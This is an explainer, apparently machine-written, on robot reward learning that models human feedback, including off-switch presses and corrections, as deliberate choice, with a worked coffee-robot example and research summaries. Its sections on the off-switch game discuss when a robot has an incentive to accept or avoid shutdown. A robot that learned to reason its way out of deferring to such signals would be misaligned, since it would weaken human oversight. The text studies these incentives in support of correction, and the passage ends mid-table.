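# Modelling human feedback as deliberate choice in robot value learning, including shutdown and correction signals

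## What it means to treat feedback as a choice

Reward learning is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a robot works out what a person wants from their behaviour. Engineers took it up because they find it very hard to write down a goal that leads to good behaviour in every situation. People who live or work near a robot give it plenty of evidence, often without meaning to, when they push its arm aside, rate a finished job, take over the controls or press the off switch. The designer has to decide how much the robot may conclude from each event, which depends on how the event came about.

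*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) contrasts a robot that a person switches off with one that random lightning disables. Both robots stop halfway through their task, but only the switch-off is evidence of what the person wants, because their wishes led them to press the button, whereas the lightning would have struck regardless.

Treating feedback as a choice also affects what the robot does before anyone presses the off switch. Suppose a robot can carry out a plan worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch. If the designer assumes that the person allows the plan with a fixed probability p, whatever U is, then waiting is worth p × U, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot never has a positive reason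 to wait, and that a robot has one only when it treats the person's decision as depending on U.

Some designers do want a robot to ignore stops when it learns. The off-switch paper discusses work on interruptible agents by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, who looked for conditions under which an algorithm learns the best behaviour for a given reward function as though nobody had interfered. That suits a designer who already trusts the reward function, but it helps little when the robot still has to learn the reward function.

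### A robot, a rug and three hypotheses

A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions a robot goes through on a task. A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how good it is for the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) defines reward over trajectories and illustrates its ideas with a small grid world that has a rug in the middle. This section uses a similar example with a rug.

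A household robot is carrying coffee to someone's desk. It can take a short route across a rug, take a longer route around it, or stop where it is. It does not know which of three reward functions the person has.

| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Cross the rug | Take the detour | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the rug does not matter | 0.7 | +2 | +1 | 0 |
| B: the rug must stay clean | 0.2 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
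| C: the errand is unwanted | 0.1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The prior is the robot's set of probabilities before any feedback. If each reward is weighted by its prior probability, crossing the rug is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 on average, the detour is worth 0.7 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7, and stopping is worth 0. The robot therefore sets off across the rug.

The decision is close and depends on the probabilities of A, B and C. Crossing is better than the detour only if A is more than three times as probable as B. C doesn't affect this comparison because both routes are equally bad if nobody wants the coffee. Crossing is better than stopping only if the probability of A is above one half, and the detour is better than stopping only if the probability of C is below one third.

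Feedback moves these probabilities through Bayes' rule. For each hypothesis, the robot multiplies the prior by the probability that the person would have given this feedback if the hypothesis were true, and then it rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In symbols, with r for a reward function and c for the feedback:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r)

The rule is uncontroversial, but people disagree about P(c | r), the robot's model of how feedback comes about. For a robot that halts at the edge of the rug, there are at least four ways to specify this model, ranging from assuming no intent behind the halt to assuming a good deal of it.

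### A random event, or a choice for its immediate result

Suppose first that a power fault stopped the robot, and that faults occur on one errand in a hundred whoever the coffee is for. The robot multiplies all three priors by 0.01, rescales, and gets 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again. It infers nothing about the person's wishes from a random stop, and when the power returns it heads back across the rug.

Researchers sometimes model human feedback as partly random, much as they might model a power fault. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) is a paper on robots that learn from people's comparisons between pairs of trajectory segments. It includes a test with a "mistaken" simulated teacher, who always knows the better segment but whose answer the experimenters flip with probability 0.1 or 0.15. Because the flips are equally likely on easy and hard comparisons, they produce labels that "no reward function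 can explain". The paper also tests a stochastic teacher, who errs mainly when the two segments are nearly as good as each other. These errors still depend on the teacher's preferences, so a robot can learn from how often they occur.

The stochastic teacher belongs to a different model, in which the person picks whatever gives the best immediate result, with some errors. To apply this model to a stop, the robot needs to know what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues suggest that someone who turns a robot off has implicitly chosen a halted trajectory over the one the robot was about to complete. Pressing saves the person 2 points under B or C but loses 2 points under A, where a press would therefore be an error.

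Suppose the person presses 5 percent of the time under A and 90 percent of the time under B or C. The Boltzmann model, the usual formula, derives such figures from the rewards. After one stop, the robot's probabilities are about 0.11 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.30 for C. The robot infers that crossing was probably a mistake, and on the next errand it takes the detour. But the detour is now worth only 0.11, barely better than staying put. Because the stop was equally likely under B and C, their ratio is still two to one, and the robot still has little idea whether the person minds about the rug or never wanted coffee.

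In this model, a person can give the robot information without trying to teach it. Jeon and colleagues call this leaked information. For example, if a carpet beside a paved path is pristine, a newly arrived robot can infer that people have been avoiding the carpet.

Choice models of this sort remain standard. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) adopts the framework, including the treatment of "off" as a choice between a halted trajectory and a continued one. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) states that the field typically assumes an optimal or noisily optimal teacher, and that human input routinely falls short of this standard.

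### The assistance game, and choosing in order to teach

People often know that a robot is learning from them, which gives them a reason to behave differently. The usual framework for this is the assistance game, a model in which the person and the robot both try to maximize the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that most later work uses, and the framework is also known by that name. An earlier version by Fern and others, the hidden-goal decision process, treated the person as part of the environment.

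At the start of the game, a state of the world and a set of reward parameters are drawn at random, and only the human sees the parameters. Both players know the prior probability of each set. At every step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. This avoids a problem with simply copying human goals. A robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it should not want coffee for itself.

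It also gives the human a reason to teach, even though teaching isn't part of the rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with the example of an office-supply factory. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

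A human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the immediate result, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that expects her to act that way infers that θ is below one half, estimates its average as 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each item instead, she earns 1.00, and the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She therefore earns 0.02 less from her own items but 4.1 more from the robot's. In the optimal solution to the game, everyone with θ between 41/92 and 51/92 makes one of each, whereas a person who considered only her own two items would do so only at θ = 0.5.

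Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call a person who acts for the result literal and a person who acts to inform the robot pedagogic. In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a goal and wants to know whether grass is off limits. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses grass and pavement equally often, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds that grass is allowed, then sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it concludes there is a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. If it assumes the person is pedagogic, it concludes there is no chance.

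In the rug example, a person could teach through when she stops the robot. A literal person who dislikes the robot's plan doesn't care whether she stops it in the kitchen or at the edge of the rug, because the reward is 0 either way. A teacher might let the robot reach the rug to show that the rug is the problem, but stop it in the kitchen if she would rather have no coffee. Suppose that under B a teacher stops the robot at the rug 80 percent of the time and in the kitchen 10 percent, that under C these figures are reversed, and that the 5 percent of mistaken stops under A are split evenly between the two places. After a stop at the rug, the robot then assigns B a probability of 0.85, and C drops to 0.05. The detour is worth 0.84, compared with 0.11 under the literal reading. If the person was merely slow to reach the button, the robot has inferred too much from the timing of the stop.

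There is good evidence that people teach this way. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review experiments on how adults and children choose examples for a learner. Someone explaining even numbers will offer 2, 4, 6 rather than 2, 2, 2, though both lists are correct. A learner who knows that the examples are meant to help can conclude more from them. Ho and Griffiths also report that people use rewards to tell a learning algorithm whether it is heading in the right direction. Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat such rewards as a quantity to maximise, contrary to what the people giving them expect.

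For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created one in the video game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible designs the player has in mind. They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common way of training chatbots, where the human gives ratings from outside the task. In the assistance game, the human is another agent acting in the same world. A simulated player working alone completed about 71 percent of the house with 200 building actions. With the assistant, the pair completed about 80 percent, and the player used 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant. When the assistant built the walls too high and the player removed one extra block,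 the assistant removed the rest.

The game is hard even though the players share an aim, because every human action has to earn reward and carry information at once, and the players start without an agreed code. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied a version with many rounds in which the human's preferences may change. They found efficient learning methods whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

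### A choice made to steer the learner

The assistance game assumes that the person and the robot want the same thing, which becomes doubtful as soon as several people share one robot. Strategic feedback is feedback that someone chooses in order to influence what the learner ends up doing, and it may misreport that person's preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) model people who label data for an AI system and skew their answers so that the finished system serves their own reward function. They note that existing methods typically assume honest answers. They also distinguish this problem from data corruption, in which an adversary tampers with some of the samples, because their labellers are acting on ordinary preferences.

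Suppose the coffee drinker has a flatmate who wants the robot to do his laundry. He presses stop 90 percent of the time, whatever the coffee drinker thinks about rugs. A robot that knew this would infer nothing about her wishes from his press and go back to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, just as it did after the power fault, though it could still learn something about the flatmate.

A robot that assumes his press is honest switches to the detour. If he then stops it on the detour too, and the robot assumes that someone who wanted the coffee would do that only 5 percent of the time, its probability for C rises to 0.88 and it gives up the errand, so he gets the robot after two presses.

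Direct evidence that people try to steer a learner comes from outside robotics. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which researchers told participants different things about how a music recommender worked and whether they would get personal recommendations later. This information changed how participants behaved when they used the recommender. Some said they had been trying to help the algorithm, and others said they had been hiding information from it. A music recommender differs greatly from a household robot, though, and people may put less effort into managing a machine they can simply switch off.

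## Listing the options the person had

The meaning of an off-switch press depends on whether the switch was the person's only control or they could just as easily have nudged the robot onto a different path. Jeon and colleagues turned this point into a method that covers most kinds of feedback. The designer lists the options the person had and states what the robot would do under each one. They then use two formulas to update the probability of each candidate reward function based on the person's choice.

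### The recipe

Jeon and colleagues call the list of options the choice set, C. If the robot shows someone two trajectories and asks which is better, the designer knows that C contains exactly those two. Usually the person isn't given a list, so the designer has to guess what the options were. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the designer can infer that C also included at least leaving it alone.

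Reward functions assign numbers to trajectories, and a button press isn't a trajectory, so the designer also needs a grounding, ψ, which matches each option to the trajectory it would lead to. For example, pressing "off" leads to the trajectory in which the robot halts, and doing nothing leads to the planned one. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the robot uses their average reward.

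The Boltzmann model then gives the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, including c itself. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely the person's choices follow reward. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person picks the best option more reliably. The examples below use β = 1, though in practice a designer would have to estimate β.

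Every option on the list adds a term to the denominator of the fraction, so the options a person didn't take also affect what the robot learns. The robot then updates its priors with Bayes' rule.

| Feedback | Options the person had | Trajectory each option leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | The trajectory itself |
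| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Off | Press "off" or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the planned path |
| Reward and punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environment under that function |

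In experiments, people scored a robot by comparing its behavior with what they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a punishment as a preference for the trajectory the person expected over the one the robot took. The robot has to guess the expected trajectory, which it may never have seen.

A proxy reward is a reward function that a designer writes down and checks in a few test environments. Suppose an engineer tests the coffee robot in a kitchen without a rug. Hypotheses A (the rug does not matter) and B (the rug must stay clean) produce the same behaviour there, so the engineer might write down either one. A robot that treats the written function as final may cross rugs in other people's homes. If it treats the function as evidence, it stays unsure about rugs and can be careful around them.

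The robot learns only about things on which the options differ. In Jeon and colleagues' grid world, when a person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot learns about the rug but not about the goal. It learns about the goal too from a demonstration, because the person could have demonstrated a path that ended somewhere else. The same applies to spoken instructions. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay put.

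Because all feedback goes through one formula, a robot can combine several kinds by multiplying their probabilities. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table. A designer's proxy reward produced good behaviour in two training scenes, but it was also consistent with reward functions that produced bad behaviour in two other scenes. After the person had improved one trajectory and answered one comparison, every remaining reward function produced the right behaviour in all four scenes. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, which is reasonable when the robot asks for one kind at a time. For people who can choose the kind of feedback themselves, Jeon and colleagues propose a two-stage model.

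### One stop, two lists

In the rug example, the robot heads for the rug and the person presses the switch. The rewards and priors are unchanged, and C is still the hypothesis that the errand is unwanted.

Suppose first that the person could only press "off" or do nothing. Under A these options are worth 0 and 2. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(2) = 7.39, the probability of a press is 1 / (1 + 7.39) = 0.1192. Under B and C, doing nothing is worth −2, and exp(−2) = 0.135, so the probability of a press is 1 / (1 + 0.135) = 0.8808. The robot multiplies these figures by the priors:

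- A: 0.7 × 0.1192 = 0.0834
- B: 0.2 × 0.8808 = 0.1762
- C: 0.1 × 0.8808 = 0.0881

The three products add up to 0.3477. Dividing each by that total gives 0.24 for A, 0.51 for B and 0.25 for C. Crossing the rug is now worth −1.04 on average and the detour is worth 0.24, so the robot's best next action is the detour.

Now suppose the person could also have pushed the robot towards the detour. Under C, a push would not have helped, so the probability of a stop falls only from 0.88 to 0.79. Under B, it falls from 0.88 to 0.26, because someone who just wants a clean rug would probably have pushed. After the same stop, the probabilities are now 0.33 for A, 0.27 for B and 0.41 for C. The detour is worth −0.22, and the robot does best to stay off.

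| Options on the list | What the person does | A | B | C | Robot's best next act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, nothing | Stops the robot | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | Take the detour |
| Off, nothing | Nothing | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.02 | Cross the rug |
| Off, push, nothing | Stops the robot | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.41 | Stay off |
| Off, push, nothing | Pushes towards the detour | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.03 | Take the detour |
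| Off, push, nothing | Nothing | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 | Cross the rug |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

The contrast is sharper for a perfectly reliable person. As β grows without limit, the chosen option must be at least as good as every other option on the list. With two options, a stop rules out A and leaves B and C at odds of two to one. With three options, a stop also rules out B, and the robot is certain that nobody wants coffee.

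Silence moves the probabilities a long way under either list, but it is evidence only if the person was watching. Someone in another room had no chance to press anything. If the robot thinks there was an even chance that she was watching, silence on the two-option list raises A from 0.7 to about 0.80 instead of 0.95. (Some trainers stay silent on purpose to show approval, which calls for a different model.)

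A person who is present can also miss an option. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper packet. A robot that lists both packets as her options infers that she likes flashy packaging and is happy to pay more for fewer peanuts. The designer should therefore list the options the person had in mind, which may be fewer than those physically available.

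### When the list is wrong

Freedman and colleagues call this kind of error choice-set misspecification, and they studied its effects in simulation. They used four 20-by-20 grid worlds, each with lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best path on her own list of options, and the robot interpreted the demonstration using a different list. They measured regret, the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list.

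The researchers drew the lists at random and sorted the mismatches by how the two lists overlapped and by whether the person had access to the best path on either list. They ran 24 trials of each kind.

| Was the best path open to the person? | Robot's list compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too short | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too long | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some paths missing, some extra | −0.001 |
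| No | Too long | 0.228 |
| No | Some paths missing, some extra | 2.059 |

Median regret was 0 for every kind of mismatch, so a wrong list often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. The mean of 2.059 comes largely from a few very bad trials, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7.

Regret can be negative because a wrong list sometimes happens to push the robot towards the true reward function. When the best path was open to the person, short and long lists gave exactly opposite results, because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns one error into the other and reverses its effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that average regret is zero if the person would pick the same path from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its swap. A designer who always forgets the same option can't count on the errors cancelling out.

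The very bad trials can arise when the path the person chose is the worst one on the robot's list. In one example, the person had only two paths, both poor, and chose the one that touched slightly less lava. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter or touched less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava, when in fact they wanted a short walk that avoided it.

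Freedman and colleagues also tested a plausible human mistake. Their simulated person considered only paths that finished at the goal, since "goal" suggests an end point. The robot's list of her options included one more path, which avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Because she hadn't chosen that path, the robot assumed that she had considered and rejected it. This one extra path caused a regret of 0.666.

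They suggest that designers should make the list too long rather than too short, which makes the worst kind of mismatch less likely. This is a reasonable default, but the evidence comes from demonstrations in toy worlds with mostly random lists, and a long list also has drawbacks. Suppose the coffee drinker wants a clean rug and doesn't know that the robot responds to pushes, but the robot's list includes them. Every time the robot heads for the rug and she doesn't push it, the odds of C against B triple, whether she stops the robot or does nothing. If she stops it on three mornings in a row, the robot gives C a probability of 0.92 and concludes that she doesn't want coffee. With the correct list, it would give B a probability of 0.66.

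### Options that are nearly the same

Designers who write long lists also tend to include many versions of the same option. A person can push a robot towards the detour gently or firmly, with either hand, slightly earlier or later. If the designer lists ten pushes that all lead to the same detour, the denominator of the Boltzmann formula has ten terms for pushing, and any single push becomes less probable, especially under A and B.

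With ten pushes on the list, one push leaves the robot's probabilities at 0.68 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.07 for C, close to the priors. With a single push on the list, they were 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03. A stop, by contrast, counts as stronger evidence when the list has ten pushes, because the person passed up ten options instead of one, and C rises to 0.60 instead of 0.41. The person's wishes and actions are the same in both cases, so the results differ only because the designer counted the pushes differently.

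Choice theorists have known about the duplicates problem for decades, but it matters more in robotics because trajectories form a continuum, so any path has countless others within a centimetre of it. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes how a robot learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible trajectories, and too much from one that resembles few.

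Bobu and colleagues tested how people choose by asking online participants to pick a path across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group had a good path on the left and an equally long one on the right, and 47.5 percent went left. A second group, of 37 people, also saw two more right-hand paths of the same length. The Boltzmann model predicts that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, because this group had three ways to go right, but 41 percent went left.

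Their alternative model, LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how many similar options surround it, judging similarity by features such as distance from an obstacle. Ten identical pushes would then count as one, and the figures in the rug example would return to those in the three-option table. For the online study, LESS predicts that the extra paths make no difference and 47.5 percent still go left. The observed 41 percent differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. With only 37 people, though, the test could easily have missed a real gap of six points.

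In simulation, each model led to better inference when the simulated person followed it, so the case for LESS depends on whether people behave as it predicts. Bobu and colleagues also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Nobody can list every path the arm might take, so programmers usually draw a sample. The team drew ten samples at each of several sizes and compared the robot's conclusions. In the laptop task, conclusions from a single demonstration varied more under the Boltzmann model than under LESS for samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths, but the difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000.

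The result reversed when they pooled the demonstrations from all 12 people. Boltzmann inference was then more consistent, probably because a few unusual demonstrations dominated it whichever sample the robot used. The team couldn't check whether the consistent conclusions were correct, because it had no way of knowing the participants' true reward functions.

### Applying the recipe to larger problems

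The size of the list becomes a serious obstacle outside toy examples. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the recipe often can't be applied directly to demonstrations, because the set of options is very large and possibly infinite. It proposes treating feedback as orderings of trajectories instead. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* keeps the recipe but splits a demonstration into a choice at each step among the actions available there. It scores each action by the total reward the robot can expect after taking it. This makes each list short but requires computing those totals for every candidate reward function.

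*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) tested a third way of shortening the list in a broader study of deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent both the reward function and the robot's behaviour. For each demonstration, the list contained only that demonstration and a trajectory from an agent acting at random. Metz and colleagues found that random behaviour was a better alternative than other mediocre attempts.

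The study covered six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of typical situations, and preferences between such descriptions. The team simulated all of it using the true reward function or expert agents, usually with 10,000 items per dataset. They then trained new agents on the learned reward functions in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and motorway driving.

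Comparisons are the usual choice in this field, but other kinds of feedback matched or beat them across the environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three environments, some agents performed as well as the experts. In others, such as the swimming task and one with a four-legged robot, agents trained on feedback performed much worse than those trained on the true reward.

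Metz and colleagues also added errors to the feedback. They use β for the amount of error, so a larger β means a less reliable person, the reverse of its meaning here. Feedback based on descriptions was least affected. Reward functions learned from ratings and comparisons diverged more from the true one. A moderate amount of error sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, possibly because it kept the network from overfitting to pairs whose members were nearly equal in quality.

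A learned reward function could differ a good deal from the true one and still be useful. Reward functions learned from demonstrations and corrections tracked the true reward least closely, yet agents trained on demonstrations performed almost as well as experts in a humanoid robot environment. Averaging the reward functions from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one environment but did no better than average in another.

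Ratings fit the recipe less well than the paper's list of choice sets suggests. The list matches every score from 1 to 10 to the same trajectory, the one the person is rating. Under the Boltzmann formula, all ten scores would then be equally likely whatever the person wanted, and the robot would learn nothing from the rating. In practice, Metz and colleagues trained the network to predict the score directly. Their study also left out the off switch and involved no human participants, so it can't show whether people consider the options on these lists.

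### How a wrong list shows in the data

A missing option is easy to spot once somebody uses it. If the robot's list contains only "off" and "nothing", a push has zero probability under every reward function, so a single push shows that the list is incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot then fall back on some safe behaviour.

A listed option that people don't have is harder to detect, because the only sign is that nobody uses it. With the three-option list and the priors above, about 32 percent of people should push the robot when it heads for the rug. If ten different people all stop it or do nothing, which has a probability of about 2 percent under the model, the designer should find out whether anyone knows that pushing works.

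Another sign of near-duplicates is that people choose the crowded part of the list less often than the model predicts, as they did in the online study of paths around an obstacle. The designer can also repeat the inference with the same behaviour and a fresh sample of alternatives. If the robot's conclusion changes, it depends too heavily on which alternatives were sampled.

The most harmful mismatch between the robot's list and the options the person had may go unnoticed. When someone's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, it perfectly fits the hypothesis that they want the opposite of what they really want. A designer whose robot concludes that a person likes lava should check the list before believing the result. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot could do some of this checking itself, by noticing when a choice looks unrealistic and asking the person which options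 they had.

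## Judging how reliable the person is and what they believe

Two people with the same wishes and the same options can give a robot different feedback. One may press the wrong button more often, while the other may wrongly believe that the robot's wheels leave marks on the rug. Designers usually model all these differences with the rationality coefficient β, which suits random slips but works badly for false beliefs and systematic mistakes.

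### Where the Boltzmann model comes from

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by how few assumptions it requires. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They reduce this idea to one number, ε, the average reward the person loses by not choosing the best option on the list.

Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall, so the designer needs a rule for picking one. Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy: among all the probability distributions that fit the known facts, take the most spread out. Write p(c) for the probability that the person picks option c, and r(c) for the reward of the trajectory it leads to. The designer then maximises the entropy

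H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

under two conditions. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average reward, Σ p(c) × r(c), must equal the best available reward minus ε. The standard method gives each condition a multiplier, here λ for the total and β for the average reward, and sets the derivative for each p(c) to zero:

−log p(c) − 1 + λ + β × r(c) = 0

Solving this gives p(c) = exp(λ − 1) × exp(β × r(c)). The factor exp(λ − 1) is the same for every option and makes the probabilities add up to 1, so this is the Boltzmann formula. Each value of ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option.

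When the robot heads for the rug and the person can only press "off" or do nothing, the two options differ by 2 points under every hypothesis. A wrong choice loses 2 points, so ε is twice the probability of a wrong choice. At β = 1, the person chooses wrongly 12 percent of the time and ε is 0.24. At β = 0.2, she chooses wrongly 40 percent of the time, and at β = 5, about once in 22,000 decisions.

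The derivation shows what a designer should assume when they know only the average shortfall, but it isn't evidence about how people choose. The Boltzmann model gives every option some probability, whereas someone who satisfices in the ordinary sense would never take an option below her threshold. The model also treats errors as independent, so it can't represent a person who repeatedly makes the same mistake.

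A person's β depends on her options and the scale of the rewards, so it is not a fixed trait. Suppose that under hypothesis A (the rug does not matter) she falls short of the best available reward by 0.24 on average. If she can only stop the robot or leave it alone, her β is 1. If she can also push it towards the detour, the same shortfall gives a β of about 1.56. Doubling every reward halves the β that describes the same behaviour. A designer who copies a value of β from someone else's experiment therefore needs the same reward scale and a similar list of options.

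### One stop at different settings of β

Suppose the person stops the robot once on its way to the rug. The priors are still 0.7 for A, 0.2 for B (the rug must stay clean) and 0.1 for C (the errand is unwanted), and only β changes.

| β | A | B | C | Value of the detour | Further evidence for A over B needed before the robot crosses again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 1.3 to 1 |
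| 1 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 6 to 1 |
| 5 | about 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | about 0 | 19,000 to 1 |

The detour is the best next action in every row, and would be for any finite β above about 0.08, so a rough estimate of β is enough for a designer who only needs to know what the robot will do next. But β strongly affects how easily later evidence can change the robot's beliefs. If the person leaned on the switch by accident, a robot that assumes β = 0.2 needs only slight evidence to go back to crossing the rug. A robot that assumes β = 5 has practically ruled out the truth, and will keep off the rug despite almost any amount of later feedback.

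### Measuring β instead of assuming it

Researchers often leave β at 1 or use one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested how much this harms reward learning. To remedy it, they add a calibration phase in which the experimenter tells the person which reward function to pursue and then collects feedback. Because the reward function is known, β is the only unknown in the Boltzmann formula, and the robot picks the value that makes the observed feedback most probable.

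To estimate β for the off switch, a designer might ask someone to act as though the rug didn't matter and then send the robot across it 40 times. If she stops it four times by mistake, the fitted β is half the logarithm of 36/4, or 1.1. A small sample can overstate β. If she makes no mistakes in 20 crossings, the best-fitting β is infinite, but someone who errs 14 percent of the time would have about a 1 in 20 chance of doing the same. A cautious designer would use 0.91, the β that matches a 14 percent error rate.

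Ghosal and colleagues ran their simulations on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, where the reward depended on the colours the agent stepped on. Each simulated person gave five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, and then five on an unknown one. When the feedback was very noisy, robots with a fitted β chose much better behaviour than robots that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as robots that knew the true value. This held for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. (The study treats an emergency stop as a choice of when to end the trajectory, so the list has one option for each time step.)

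Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. Ghosal and colleagues explain this by showing that a higher β concentrates the robot's probabilities on fewer reward functions. They also show that when the person chooses wrongly, the probability of that choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as β rises. They recommend guessing a low β when no good estimate is available.

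They also argue that guessing a low β is safe with a perfectly reliable person, because the true reward function remains a best fit at any β. This is not true in general, because a reward function with wider gaps between the options can fit the same perfect choices better, even if it is not the person's. The simulations are better evidence for guessing low, since underestimating β in them did little harm to the robot's behaviour.

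β also affects which feedback a robot should ask for. Jeon and colleagues had found, with a simulated person who made no errors, that demonstrations taught the robot most at the start and comparisons helped later with fine details. Ghosal and colleagues found that the order depends on reliability. At high β demonstrations were the most informative, but at low β comparisons were better, even when the person was equally reliable at both. A noisy demonstrator has a huge number of options, many of which reveal little about the reward. In a comparison the robot can choose two options that differ in a useful way.

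A small user study supports the case for separate values of β. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard by having the agent move six times a second and keep moving in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. They fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested the robot on the fifth. Fitting improved what the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and helped most when the robot could choose the type of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence.

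Calibration depends on people being able to adopt someone else's goal and pursue it as they would their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a robot could instead estimate β and the reward function together from ordinary feedback. People would then not have to pretend, but the inference would be harder because the robot must infer two unknowns from the same choices.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

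People look only a short way ahead, overrate their luck, and judge an experience by its most intense moment. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied such biases by changing parts of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning. Under this equation, the value of a situation is the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value. A short-sighted planner discounts the future more heavily, an optimist overestimates the probability of good outcomes, and a loss-averse planner gives losses more weight than gains.

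The researchers simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner in 20 small random decision problems. When the robot knew the person's bias exactly, it learned more about the reward from seven of the eight kinds, in at least one setting of each, than it could from a perfect planner. The exception was a model based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses.

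A bias helps the robot learn when it makes people with different wishes behave differently. In a driving simulation, Chan and colleagues used four reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whichever reward function they had, so the robot learned almost nothing. One who planned only three steps ahead merged in some cases but pulled off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

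The same thing can happen with the off switch. Suppose the coffee drinker doesn't think about the rug until the robot reaches it, but an unwanted errand would annoy her from the start. She lets the robot leave the kitchen, then stops it at the edge of the rug. The table compares a robot that knows this about her with one that assumes she looks ahead and makes random errors. Both robots use β = 1.

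| Robot's model of the person | A, B, C after silence in the kitchen | A, B, C after the stop at the rug | Robot's best next act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead, with random errors | 0.95, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Cross the rug |
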